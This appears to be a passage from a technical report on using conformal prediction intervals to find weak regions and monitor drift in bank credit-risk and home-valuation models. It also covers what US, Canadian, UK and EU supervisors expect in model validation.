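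LGD in real data tends to have two peaks. Many defaulted loans lose almost nothing, because the borrower catches up or the collateral covers the debt, and many others lose most of their value. Ranta-aho (2025) calls this shape characteristic of LGD in *Simulaatioperusteinen tappio-osuusmallirakenteiden arviointi*, a master's thesis written with the Finnish bank OP that uses simulations to compare LGD models. Suppose half of a group of loans lose about 5% and half lose about 85%. A model that minimizes squared error estimates 45%, and a single interval has to run from about 5% to 85% to cover both halves, even though no loan loses anything close to 45%. Two short ranges, such as 0% to 10% and 80% to 90%, would describe the group better. Conformal prediction can return separate ranges like these with a suitable score, and a validator could then look for a feature that predicts which peak a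 loan belongs to.

Combining PD and LGD into one loss figure creates a different problem. If 2% of loans default, the other 98% have zero loss, so giving every loan an interval that contains only zero achieves 98% coverage. Insurers face the same problem because most policies have no claim in a given year. *Conformal prediction for frequency-severity modeling* (Graziadei, Marques and colleagues, 2023) extends split conformal prediction to insurance models that estimate how often claims occur and how large they are. To find where its models are unreliable, a bank would learn more by calibrating LGD intervals on defaulted loans alone and checking PD separately.

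### Upper limits for losses

A loan that loses less than expected rarely harms a bank, so an upper limit on the loss is often more useful than an interval. In an invented example, a model estimated the loss given default (LGD) of 19 defaulted loans. The errors, actual minus estimated LGD in percentage points, were −22, −18, −15, −12, −10, −8, −6, −5, −3, −1, 0, 2, 4, 7, 11, 16, 24, 35 and 48.

With absolute errors and an alpha of 0.1, the margin is 35 points, so a loan with an estimated LGD of 40% gets an interval from 5% to 75%. The model never overestimated by more than 22 points, so nearly all the misses would be losses above 75% rather than below 5%. To limit such misses to 5% of loans, the bank sorts the signed errors and takes the 19th smallest, which gives a margin of 48 points and an upper limit of 88%. On a $200,000 loan, the upper limit rises from $150,000 to $176,000.

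*Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (Cuonzo and Deliu, 2026) calibrates the two ends of the interval separately and then combines them. With a 5% miss rate on each side, the loan's interval would run from 18% to 88%, as wide as the first one but better placed. The bank can also divide the misses unequally, for example 2% above and 8% below. The 2% limit needs at least 49 defaulted loans. In the paper's simulations, separate calibration controlled the miss rate on each side better than ordinary two-sided intervals did, especially when outcomes were skewed.

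They also recommend keeping negative scores instead of setting them to zero when the limits come from quantile regression. This lets calibration tighten a limit that was too cautious.

*Conformal prediction of future insurance claims in the regression problem* (Hong, 2025) builds intervals from zero to an upper limit and links them to Solvency II, the European rules on insurers' capital. Those rules refer to a loss with a 1-in-200 chance of being exceeded in a year. A conformal limit at that level requires at least 199 past claims, but it would apply to a single claim, and the capital rule concerns the insurer's total loss. Adding up the limits for individual claims or loans doesn't give a limit with the same probability for the total, because it ignores how often losses occur together.

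The validator can find weak regions by mapping the distance between the estimated LGD and its upper limit. For example, a first mortgage and a second mortgage of $300,000 each might both have an estimated LGD of 20%, but upper limits of 35% and 75%. The possible loss beyond the estimate is then $45,000 on the first mortgage and $165,000 on the second.

### Applicants the bank rejected

All of these calibration sets leave out applicants the bank refused. Suppose 10,000 people apply, the bank approves 6,000, and its prediction sets cover the true outcome for 90% of those approved. Coverage among the other 4,000 could be anything from 0% to 100%, so coverage for all applicants is between 54% and 94%. Adding more approved loans to the calibration data doesn't narrow this range.

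How much the bank can infer about rejected applicants depends on why it rejected them. If it used only recorded features and approved some people in every region of the feature space, it can give more weight to approved borrowers who resemble the rejected applicants. This isn't possible with a strict cut-off, because no approved borrower lies beyond it. If loan officers also relied on information missing from the data, such as an unconvincing explanation for a missed payment, rejected applicants may be riskier than approved ones with identical recorded features, and weighting can't correct for that.

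LGD data are also missing many recent defaults, because the bank knows the final loss only after it has finished collecting, which can take years. A recent calibration set therefore contains mostly defaults that were resolved quickly. If defaults that take longer to resolve have larger losses, the upper limits on loss will be too low.

A lender can fill part of the first gap by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. At a default rate of 20%, it would need about 45 such loans to expect the nine defaults that calibration by label requires. If each default costs $9,000, those nine would cost about $81,000.

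## Do the flags still work when the data change after deployment?

The flags can reveal a change in the kinds of cases a model receives, but not a change in how those cases turn out. The first is called an input shift, or covariate shift, and an example is more applicants with large card debts. The second is called a relation shift, or concept shift, and an example is borrowers with the same income and debts defaulting more often. An interval's width depends on the case's features and on an earlier calibration, so a new mix of inputs can immediately change the share of wide intervals. A relation shift doesn't change the widths but usually lowers coverage, which the bank can measure only when it has outcomes.

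### A loan portfolio in a recession

In an invented example, a bank sets alpha at 0.05. Before a recession, a fifth of its borrowers are higher-risk and the rest are low-risk. Its model correctly gives low-risk borrowers a PD of 5% and higher-risk borrowers a PD of 30%. With the plain probability score, q is 0.70. Low-risk borrowers get the set {0}, and higher-risk borrowers get {0, 1}, which the bank treats as a flag. In the recession, the actual default rates may rise to 12% for low-risk borrowers and 45% for higher-risk borrowers, but the model's PDs stay the same.

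| Situation | Higher-risk borrowers, all flagged | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before the recession | 20% | 96.0% |
| More higher-risk borrowers | 40% | 97.0% |
| Higher default rates | 20% | 90.4% |
| Both changes | 40% | 92.8% |
| Higher default rates and stricter lending | 10% | 89.2% |

If only the mix changes, the flags double immediately and coverage stays above its 95% target. If only the default rates change, the flags stay at 20% while the share of misses more than doubles. When both happen, a validator who sees the flags double could blame the new mix for everything and overlook the higher default rates. The last row may be the most misleading because banks often tighten lending in a recession, so the share of flags can fall just as the model becomes less reliable.

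An input shift can also lower coverage if coverage was already uneven. If a region with 70% coverage grows from a fifth of homes to two fifths, and coverage elsewhere is 95%, marginal coverage falls from 90% to 85%. The flags may not show this, especially if the new homes lie outside the training data, where intervals can be too narrow.

### Why coverage checks lag

If a model predicts default within 12 months, the bank has to wait 12 months for a complete outcome. Suppose a recession begins in January. Loans whose outcomes are complete at the end of that month spent only one of their 12 months in the recession, so measured coverage worsens gradually. It doesn't reflect a full year of recession until the following January, and by then the bank has granted another year of loans using the old prediction sets.

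Checking how well the model ranks borrowers may not reveal that default rates have changed. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) warns that a model can keep applicants in nearly the same order while the default rate among applicants with the same features changes. In the example, low-risk borrowers still default less often than higher-risk ones, so the ranking looks sound.

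The bank can shorten the wait by comparing early defaults on new loans with those on older loans at the same age. It can't simply calculate coverage from the outcomes it already has, because after six months it knows who has defaulted but not who will last the full year. If half of a year's defaults normally occur in the first six months, 1,000 low-risk loans should produce about 25 defaults by then at the old rate and 60 at the new one. This comparison assumes that the timing of defaults hasn't changed, a weakness that *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) points out for all estimates of this kind.

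### Monitoring without outcomes

Solozobov tested three monitors that need no outcomes on 590,540 online payments, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. The monitors tracked the fraud model's scores, input features and uncertainty. The first 30 days served as a reference and the next five 30-day windows as tests.

When Solozobov added increasing noise to three features, the combined signal changed noticeably in all five windows. This result is optimistic because he compared each window with a copy of the same data without the added noise, which a bank would not have. When he instead left the features alone and relabelled more and more frauds as legitimate, the signal changed in none of the windows, even though the measured fraud rate fell to 0.2%. That was certain in advance because all three monitors depend only on the features.

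The uncertainty monitor, the closest of the three to interval width, responded slowly to noise. On a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (healthy), it scored 0.717 in the first noisy window, compared with 0.722 in the same window without noise. By the fifth window, the scores were 0.397 with noise and 0.576 without. The feature monitor fell to 0 in the first noisy window. A bank that wants to detect input shift quickly should therefore monitor the features directly as well as the interval widths.

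A large input shift isn't necessarily harmful. *PromptShift-CRC* (2026) found that larger jumps in input drift tended to precede fewer violations of the error target in language-model data, with correlations from −0.66 to −0.25 across all three real datasets.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-step monitoring method that a team at J.P. Morgan designed to detect only the harmful shifts.

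1. Train a second model to predict, from the features, how large the first model's error will be.
2. On labelled data, choose a cut-off for the predicted error that picks out as many cases with large actual errors as possible. In the experiments, fewer than 20% of the cases above the cut-off could have small errors.
3. Track the share of new cases above the cut-off. Raise an alarm when the rise is too large to be explained by chance.

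The second model serves the same purpose as the difficulty estimate in the scaled-error method, so the test is much like counting wide intervals with a limit on false alarms. That limit holds only if cases with small errors don't become more likely to fall above the cut-off. It could fail if the bank starts lending on many farmhouses that the second model wrongly rates as hard to value.

Amoukou and colleagues first tested the method on more than 7,000 artificial shifts in four datasets, including house prices and home-equity credit lines. They removed most of one group from the training data and then gradually brought it back, a kind of shift that should favour this monitor. It detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and about 11% of its alarms were false. It did this even though the second model explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in errors.

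A harder test used American census data, applying models trained on each state's 2014 data to other states and later years. The monitor detected only 48% of the harmful shifts, though just 2% of its alarms were false. The shifts began at case 3,300, and alarms came 427 cases later on average. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected 1% of the harmful shifts. A low share of false alarms therefore doesn't show that a monitor will catch most problems, and this one would miss a pure relation shift entirely.

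*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) has a similar aim but tracks disagreement between models. It proves that, under certain assumptions about how the data change, its monitor detects harmful shifts and resists false alarms from harmless ones.

A bank could use the approach in *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions* (2026) to find which region has shifted. A classifier predicts whether a case comes from before or after the change, and conformal prediction turns its output into a set of possible periods. If the set for a farmhouse contains only "after", homes like it have become more common. The method uses only features, so it can locate an input shift before any outcomes arrive.

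### Weighted conformal prediction

When only the inputs have shifted, the bank can correct its intervals without new outcomes. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced the method, which gives more weight to calibration cases of a kind that has become more common. The weight is a likelihood ratio,

w(x) = (how common features x are now) / (how common they were in the calibration data).

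The bank then finds the margin from the weighted errors, as it did when it used urban sales to help set a rural margin.

Suppose half of new valuations are for rural homes, compared with 7 of the 19 in the calibration set. Each rural home then gets a weight of 0.5 / (7/19) = 1.36, and each urban home 0.5 / (12/19) = 0.79. For a new rural home, the total weight, including its own, is 20.36, and errors within the margin must make up at least 90% of that, or 18.32. Errors up to $52,000 have a combined weight of only 17.64, so the margin rises to $70,000. Singh and colleagues also use these weights to estimate how often errors exceed a tolerance. With a tolerance of $40,000, the estimate for a rural home rises from 20% to about 27%.

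The correction fails if too few calibration cases resemble the new ones. If rural homes made up more than about 78% of new valuations, a new rural home would have more than a tenth of the total weight, so its interval would be infinite.

In practice, a bank has to estimate the ratio from many features. It can train a classifier to tell new inputs from calibration inputs and use the classifier's odds as weights. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes that correct coverage requires the ratio to be known exactly or well approximated.

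The method also assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed. In the recession example, if default rates rise but the mix of features stays the same, every weight is 1 and the sets don't change. Angelopoulos and colleagues mention a version for label shift, in which the overall default rate changes but defaulters and repayers each have the same mix of features as before. Its weights depend on the new default rate, which is hard to estimate before outcomes arrive.

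### Adaptive conformal inference

A relation shift calls for a method that learns from outcomes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust alpha after each one:

new alpha = old alpha + γ × (target − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 if it covered it, and γ is the step size. With a target of 0.1 and a step of 0.005, a miss lowers alpha by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, which keeps alpha steady when the miss rate is 10%. If 20% of intervals miss, alpha falls by about 0.05 over 100 outcomes, and the intervals widen.

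Gibbs and Candès tested this on daily stock-market volatility. During the 2008 financial crisis, ordinary conformal intervals for the mortgage company Fannie Mae missed far too often, while the adaptive intervals' coverage stayed within the range expected from chance. They show results for four of the 12 stocks they tested, chosen because the ordinary method clearly failed on them. However, the adaptive method did well on all 12.

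The method guarantees that the miss rate approaches the target over time, however the data change. With these settings, the two differ by at most 181/T after T outcomes, which is 18 percentage points after 1,000 outcomes and 1.8 points after 10,000. The actual difference is usually much smaller.

The guarantee omits much of what a validator needs:

- It doesn't cover any particular period. Nine years at 95% coverage and one recession year at 45% average exactly 90%.
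- It doesn't cover any particular region, unless the bank runs a separate alpha there, which then learns from far fewer outcomes.
- It doesn't limit the width. After 23 misses in a row, alpha is below zero and the next interval is infinite.

Adapting alpha can also change which cases are flagged, depending on how the threshold is set. With scaled errors, lowering alpha multiplies every interval's width by the same number. A threshold of 1.1 times the current average width would therefore flag the same cases as before, even if every interval had doubled in width. A threshold in dollars would flag more cases. The bank could also track alpha itself as a warning sign.

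Fannie Mae's volatility was known a day later, whereas a 12-month default outcome takes a year to observe. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse a version that calculates each new alpha from the one used to predict the latest known outcome. With monthly updates and a 12-month delay, the bank in effect runs 12 separate sequences, one for each calendar month, and updates each once a year. Even if every prediction set for this January's loans missed the actual outcome, next January's alpha would be only 0.0045 lower, so the bank would need a much larger step. The limit on the long-run difference between the actual and target miss rates also becomes 12 times as large. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) finds that the constants in its own guarantee grow similarly with delay.

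The bank could instead keep a single alpha and adjust it whenever an outcome arrives, but misses from old sets would keep lowering alpha for months after the newer sets had become wide enough. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) warns of this kind of overshoot. In its experiment on consumer complaints, it scales down each update so that the outcomes from one day's complaints together count as one full step.

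El Halabi and Brandt simulated delays of up to 40 steps. After a sudden change, longer delays made coverage fall further but didn't consistently slow its recovery. Most drops lasted between about 100 and 270 steps, partly because the study measured coverage over a rolling window of 100 steps. When errors were correlated over time, adapting stopped helping once the delay was about as long as the correlation lasted. For a bank, this suggests that adjusting to year-old defaults may do little good in a downturn that lasts only a year.

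### Conformal test martingales

A bank also has to decide when bad outcomes are evidence of a change. Repeating an ordinary test every month would eventually produce a false alarm. A conformal test martingale avoids this by treating the evidence as winnings from a series of bets against exchangeability.

For each new outcome, the method calculates a p-value, which is roughly the share of all scores that are at least as large as the new outcome's score. An unusually large error gets a small p-value. If the data are exchangeable, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Suppose a bettor starts with $1, and each p-value p multiplies the money by 1.5 − p. A p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The average multiplier is 1, so the bettor can't expect to gain unless the data have changed. Fourteen p-values of 0.1 in a row would turn $1 into $111.

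If the bank raises an alarm at $100, the chance that it ever raises a false one is at most 1%. In an experiment in *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), three such martingales began to rise sharply soon after the data changed and reached about 10⁷⁰. The paper suggests retraining a model when one of them crosses a chosen threshold.

The standard version also reacts to harmless changes. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) changed the mix of patients in a medical-spending dataset in a way that increased coverage, and the standard martingale still raised an alarm. Their method, also called WATCH, runs one martingale on the inputs alone and a second that uses outcomes. When the first detects a shift, the second starts weighting the calibration cases by a likelihood ratio, which prevented the needless alarm in the medical example.

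If only the outcome martingale raises an alarm, WATCH diagnoses a relation shift. If both martingales do, it diagnoses an input shift too extreme for weighting to correct. This rule could give the wrong diagnosis in a recession, which changes inputs and default rates together. WATCH might then attribute the alarms to the inputs alone.

Prinster and colleagues also measured how many cases passed between a relation shift and the alarm. The table gives averages over 200 runs.

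| Dataset | WATCH, at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | Earlier test with the same limit | WATCH, at least 20,000 cases on average before a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 |

These false-alarm limits hold only if the weights are right. A later version of the paper added a missing condition to its main theorem, but this correction doesn't affect the experiments.

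The delays are measured in outcomes, so to convert them to time a bank has to include the wait for each loan's outcome. Suppose a bank grants 100 loans a month, learns each loan's outcome after 12 months, and needs 190 outcomes to detect a relation shift that affects new loans. The alarm would come about 14 months after the shift. In a region with 5% of the loans, collecting 190 outcomes would take 38 months, so the alarm would come more than four years after the shift.

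## What do bank supervisors expect, and does this method meet it?

American supervisors expect a bank to know how reliable its models are and where they fail, but they let the bank choose its tests. Conformal prediction can provide good evidence of both. Supervisors also care about whether a model's design makes sense, why it fails, whether staff use it properly and whether several models could fail together, but interval widths provide little evidence about any of these.

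### The April 2026 guidance

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the guidance that had shaped model validation at American banks for 15 years. Bankers call the old guidance SR 11-7 and the new guidance SR 26-2, after the Federal Reserve letters that introduced them. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, but it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

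The Federal Reserve and the other agencies wrote that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they won't criticize a bank for not complying with it. In a footnote, they keep the power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The separate rule on automated valuation models (AVMs) is binding.

SR 11-7 was also called guidance, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that it was legally a rule, according to *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker. The article predicts that examiners will keep asking banks how they test and monitor their AI, regardless of what the new guidance omits.

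The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model to a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. Simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules don't count. The conformal step of sorting 19 errors and picking the 18th is close to simple arithmetic, but a quantile forest that estimates a different width for every home is probably a model. A bank that relies on the forest to map weak regions should therefore validate the forest too.

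SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which takes actions. It still covers other machine learning, including the boosted trees that many lenders use to estimate PDs. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring models and said that the three agencies planned to ask the public for information about model risk and banks' use of AI.

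### The three parts of validation

The agencies kept the three parts of validation from the 2011 guidance:

- Conceptual soundness concerns the model's design, including its assumptions, its data and the tests its developers ran. For models that are hard to assess from theory, the agencies suggest measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models.
- Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what actually happened. If errors persistently exceed the bank's own thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.
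- Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change.

The agencies describe validation as including "an assessment of a model's reliability and its limitations". This passage is the closest to the purpose of a width map. They add that sound validation identifies errors and clarifies how the bank should use the model. A finding that valuations are unreliable for homes with more than five acres would fit this description well, particularly if the validator had confirmed it on new sales.

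The guidance also ties the amount of work to a model's materiality, which depends on how much the bank's decisions rely on the model and for what purpose. An interval doesn't measure materiality. If a bank has lent $6 million against farms and $400 million against flats, a modest weakness in the flat valuations may matter more than a severe one in the farm valuations. A validator should show the amount of lending in each region next to the interval widths.

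### What the old guidance advised about uncertainty

The 2011 guidance was much more explicit about uncertain outputs. The Federal Reserve and the OCC told banks that a range of outputs could show uncertainty better than a single number and avoid "spurious precision". They also wanted tests to "identify situations where the model performs poorly or becomes unreliable", which is almost a description of a search for weak regions. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), asked banks to show that they understood a model's uncertainty and allowed for it. A bank could allow for it by adjusting the output cautiously, giving it less weight, or using it only alongside other models.

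The agencies' description of back-testing suits conformal intervals. The bank compares outcomes from a period that the developers did not use with expected ranges or confidence intervals around the model's forecasts. When outcomes fall outside the intervals, the bank checks whether the model omits an important factor, has the wrong form in some other way, or missed by chance. The wells that affect farmhouse prices would be an omitted factor, and an examiner could reasonably ask why the bank doesn't record them.

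For models of trading losses, the agencies also wanted banks to check whether misses cluster. The same check is useful for regions. Suppose 80 of 800 new sale prices fall outside their 90% intervals, as expected, but 16 of those misses are farms, and only 40 of the 800 sales were farms. The miss rate is then 40% for farms and about 8% for other homes. If the true miss rate for farms were 10%, the chance of at least 16 misses would be less than one in a million.

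The agencies warned against assuming that an estimate is conservative because it looks conservative. Picking an extreme point from an estimated distribution offers little protection if the distribution is wrong. With the constant margin of $52,000, for example, a bank might value a home estimated at $300,000 at $248,000 for lending purposes. This would restrict urban loans far more than necessary, yet a rural home could still be worth less than $248,000.

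Much of this detail is gone. The table compares the two versions on the points that matter most for interval widths.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks concerned | All supervised banks, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Uncertain outputs | Consider a range instead of a single number | No specific advice |
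| Weak regions | Identify situations where the model becomes unreliable | Identify limitations and errors |
| Outcomes outside the expected range | Investigate significant misses and find their causes | Consider changing the model if large errors persist |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |

*Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Orrick, lists other topics that the agencies no longer discuss in detail, including early warning measures, comparisons with benchmark models, and cases where staff override a model. A bank can still do all of these things, and the old text still usefully describes how to use intervals in validation, though it no longer has any official force.

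Orrick also notes that the agencies now put less emphasis on the independence of validators, and judge validation by its rigour rather than by the validators' place in the organization. This makes it more important to challenge the choices behind a width map. A developer can make most of the flags disappear by raising the threshold, or move them to other regions by changing the auxiliary model. Someone with no stake in the result should try several thresholds and auxiliary models.

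### Where Sudjianto and Zhang place the method

Sudjianto and Zhang organized their account of validation around SR 11-7, but it still fits SR 26-2 because the three parts are the same. They divide outcomes analysis into four tasks:

1. Find the segments where the model makes large errors.
2. Assess the reliability of its outputs.
3. Test whether small changes in the inputs cause large changes in the outputs.
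4. Test whether the model keeps working when the data or the economy change.

Sudjianto and Zhang put conformal prediction in the second task. They suggest that a validator who has found a region of high uncertainty identify the features that contribute most to it, improve the data on those features, and consider a different or simpler model. They also suggest that a bank might approve loans more conservatively where its estimates of creditworthiness are uncertain.

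This advice comes from practitioners, not from a supervisor. When the paper appeared, Agus Sudjianto worked at H2O.ai, a machine learning company, and the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. Aijun Zhang worked at the bank Wells Fargo, and the paper carries a notice that its views don't necessarily reflect the bank's. Both know the practical problems well, but they also helped develop PiML, which the paper recommends for outcomes analysis, so they are not neutral judges of the tools.

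For ongoing monitoring, Sudjianto and Zhang describe a way to tell a change in the relation between features and outcomes from a change in the inputs. For each new case, the bank finds the most similar cases in its validation or test data and compares the two groups' errors. Suppose new rural sales have an average error of $55,000 and the most similar older sales have an average error of $40,000. The features are alike, so a change in the mix of homes can't easily explain the difference, and the relation between features and prices has probably changed. The method needs outcomes for the new cases, so the bank still has to wait to learn which loans default. Their scheme doesn't use conformal prediction for monitoring, though a bank could add it by tracking the share of wide intervals.

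Sudjianto and Zhang treat PSI as another name for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which could mislead a validator who monitors features. The two measures are related, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed 1, while PSI has no upper limit and was 1.36 for land in the earlier example. For small changes, PSI is about eight times as large as the Jensen–Shannon divergence calculated with natural logarithms. A bank that applied the usual PSI threshold of 0.25 to the Jensen–Shannon divergence would miss many large shifts.

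### Matching the evidence to the supervisors' aims

Neither version of the American guidance names conformal prediction, and supervisors in other countries don't appear to either. This doesn't imply disapproval, because the 2026 guidance mentions few techniques and a bank can use whichever tests suit its models. The table shows how much conformal prediction contributes to each aim.

| Supervisory aim | What intervals can show | What the bank still needs |
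|---|---|---|
| Assess reliability | The likely size of errors for each kind of case | A check for consistent errors, which can leave intervals narrow |
| Identify limitations | Regions with wide intervals | New outcomes to confirm each region |
| Analyse outcomes | How often, and where, outcomes fall outside their intervals | An explanation for the misses |
| Monitor the model | Some changes in the mix of cases, and lower coverage once outcomes arrive | Earlier signs that the relation has changed |
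| Validate a vendor's model | The same evidence, without the vendor's code | Information about the model's design and development data |
| Assess conceptual soundness | Very little | A review of assumptions, features and data |
| Prevent misuse | Very little | Knowledge of how staff use the outputs |
| Assess combined risk | Nothing, if each model has separate intervals | Evidence on how the models' errors move together |

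A model can have accurate intervals and an unsound design. Suppose a bank trains its valuation model on past sales, and one feature is the size of the mortgage the buyer eventually took out. Mortgage size closely tracks sale price, so the model's errors are small in both the training and calibration data, and its intervals are narrow and cover 90% of past sales. But when the bank values a home for a new applicant, the final mortgage doesn't exist yet, so the model gets a provisional figure or none. A reviewer would quickly find this fault by reading the list of features, even though a map of interval widths based on past sales would make the model look excellent.

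Intervals also don't show why a model is weak in a region, so a bank needs a challenger model or new data to find the cause. The supervisors' wording allows a bank to report a limitation before it knows the cause. The bank should then state that the cause is unknown, because a reader could easily take "high uncertainty" to mean that the model needs rebuilding.

Misuse is even harder to detect, because an interval depends on the case and not on how the bank uses the output. The agencies point out that even a sound, accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. For example, a model might correctly give a borrower a 5% chance of default within 12 months, and a loan officer might use that figure to price a five-year loan. If the yearly risk stays the same, the borrower's chance of default over five years is about 23%. The 12-month prediction set can have exactly the right coverage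 and still be irrelevant to the decision. Intervals help with only one kind of misuse, applying a model to unfamiliar cases, and only if they widen for those cases, which they often don't.

### When several models fail together

SR 26-2 asks banks to consider model risk in aggregate, including models that share data, assumptions or methods. A separate conformal guarantee for each model doesn't address this. Suppose a bank has three models, each with intervals that miss 10% of the time. All three miss on the same loan in 0.1% of cases if the misses are independent, but in 10% of cases if they always coincide, even though each model's coverage is 90% either way.

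Such links are common in lending. An LGD model may use the AVM's estimate of a home's value, so if the AVM overvalues the home, the estimate of expected loss will be too low. A recession can raise defaults and lower house prices at the same time.

For a single loan, the bank could partly solve the problem by calibrating the models together. It would divide each model's error by its estimated difficulty, take the largest of the three results as the loan's score, and calibrate on that. All three intervals would then contain the true outcomes for at least 90% of loans. This requires past loans with all three outcomes, which in practice means defaulted loans whose collateral the bank has sold.

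A conformal guarantee still wouldn't protect the bank against a bad year for the whole portfolio, because each loan counts as a separate case. To put a 90% limit on total losses in a year, the bank would have to treat each year as one calibration case. It would need at least nine years of data and would have to assume that next year is exchangeable with them. A 99% limit would need at least 99 years. Banks use stress tests, which estimate losses in a hypothetical recession, partly because there have been so few separate crises to learn from.

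### Generative AI and the OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC has since addressed some of what SR 26-2 left out. On November 4, 2026, it published a framework for its examiners, which it announced in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean the technologies it previously called artificial intelligence, along with their potential. According to a footnote, the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance covers the rest.

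The framework has 16 components, including testing, performance monitoring and model risk management. Its main principle is that stronger controls may be appropriate where a failure would do more harm. Technical complexity is therefore a poor guide to how closely a bank should watch a system. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

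According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), monitoring under the framework may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The measures and thresholds may depend on the possible consequences, how much the system does on its own, how variable its outputs are, and how quickly it changes. The rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how important the use is. The firm stresses that the framework creates no new expectations or requirements for banks, but the framework does indicate what examiners may ask about.

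Ordinary conformal prediction is poorly suited to very rare failures, even though studying rare events, like searching for weak regions, means looking beyond the average. A bank that wanted a finite limit with a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 would need at least 9,999 labelled cases. If the vendor updated the system while the bank was collecting them, the early cases might no longer be exchangeable with new ones. Many of an agent's actions also have no single correct outcome to compare with. For a language model that answers questions, conformal sets can show where automatic grades need human review. That would be useful evidence about the testing process, but not about the system's safety.

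### Supervisors outside the United States

Canada has chosen a broader approach. Its bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), published its final *Guideline E-23* on model risk in September 2025. The guideline takes effect on May 1, 2027, and also applies to insurers and to trust and loan companies. According to *OSFI releases final guideline E-23 for model risk management and AI use*, from the law firm Blakes, it imposes requirements on the use of AI models. When financial firms asked for a narrower definition of a model, OSFI deliberately kept it broad. A Canadian bank may therefore have to treat even a simple method for setting interval widths as a model.

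OSFI also takes a broader view of harm than the American guidance, which concerns adverse financial consequences. OSFI's *Backgrounder* explains that model risk can affect consumer protection as well. A credit model that wrongly rejects many good applicants in one region may cost a bank little, but it harms those applicants. A width map might identify the region, but the bank would need outcomes for rejected applicants to prove that the model was wrong.

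In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. Its five principles cover model identification, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways to reduce model risk. Banks should be able to show that they understand and manage their models' limitations and uncertainties. Regional coverage tests could help them show this, much as they could under the American guidance.

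European capital rules more specifically require banks that use their own estimates of PD and LGD to add a margin of conservatism, an upward adjustment that reflects the likely error in those estimates. The margin applies to the average for a group of loans, while a conformal interval applies to the outcome of one loan. In the earlier example of loans that lose either about 5% or about 85%, a single interval has to span both figures. But with 400 independent past defaults, the standard error of the average loss is only 2 percentage points. A bank might then add about 3 points for this source of error, and more for problems such as missing data. A bank would be seriously mistaken to use the 85% as the margin, or to treat narrow conformal intervals as a reason to omit it.

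The European Central Bank explains how it applies the capital rules in its guide to internal models, and it added a section on machine learning in July 2025. The European Banking Authority's *Follow up report on machine learning for IRB models* (2023) includes recommendations on using machine learning within the rules (IRB refers to the use of banks' own credit estimates for capital). It also examines how those rules interact with data protection law and the EU's AI Act.

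The AI Act classifies systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, with an exception for fraud detection. Models that assess companies don't fall into this category. Providers must describe a high-risk system's accuracy and, where appropriate, how well it performs for specific groups of people. Coverage by group could be part of that description, though for a yes/no credit model the bank should report it separately for borrowers who default and those who repay. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, so a lender should check which date now applies.

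## What should a bank do with cases in a flagged region?

A bank can refer the cases to a person, restrict the model's use, add a margin of caution to its estimates, collect more data, or rebuild the model for that region. The choice depends mainly on why the model is unreliable there.

| Likely cause | Response that fits | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome noise | Lend more cautiously, or send someone to get the missing information | Farmhouses with unrecorded wells |
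| Too few similar cases | Restrict the model's use and collect data | The 500-acre estate |
| A pattern the model missed | Rebuild the model for the region | Riverside homes |
| A consistent error | Correct the estimates now and rebuild later | Overvalued new flats |
| Not yet known | Refer cases or limit use while looking for the cause | Any newly confirmed region |

The April 2026 guidance mentions most of these responses. If a bank has to use a model before validation is complete, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. If a model no longer performs as expected, the bank can change it, rebuild it, or use overlays, which are adjustments to the model's output.

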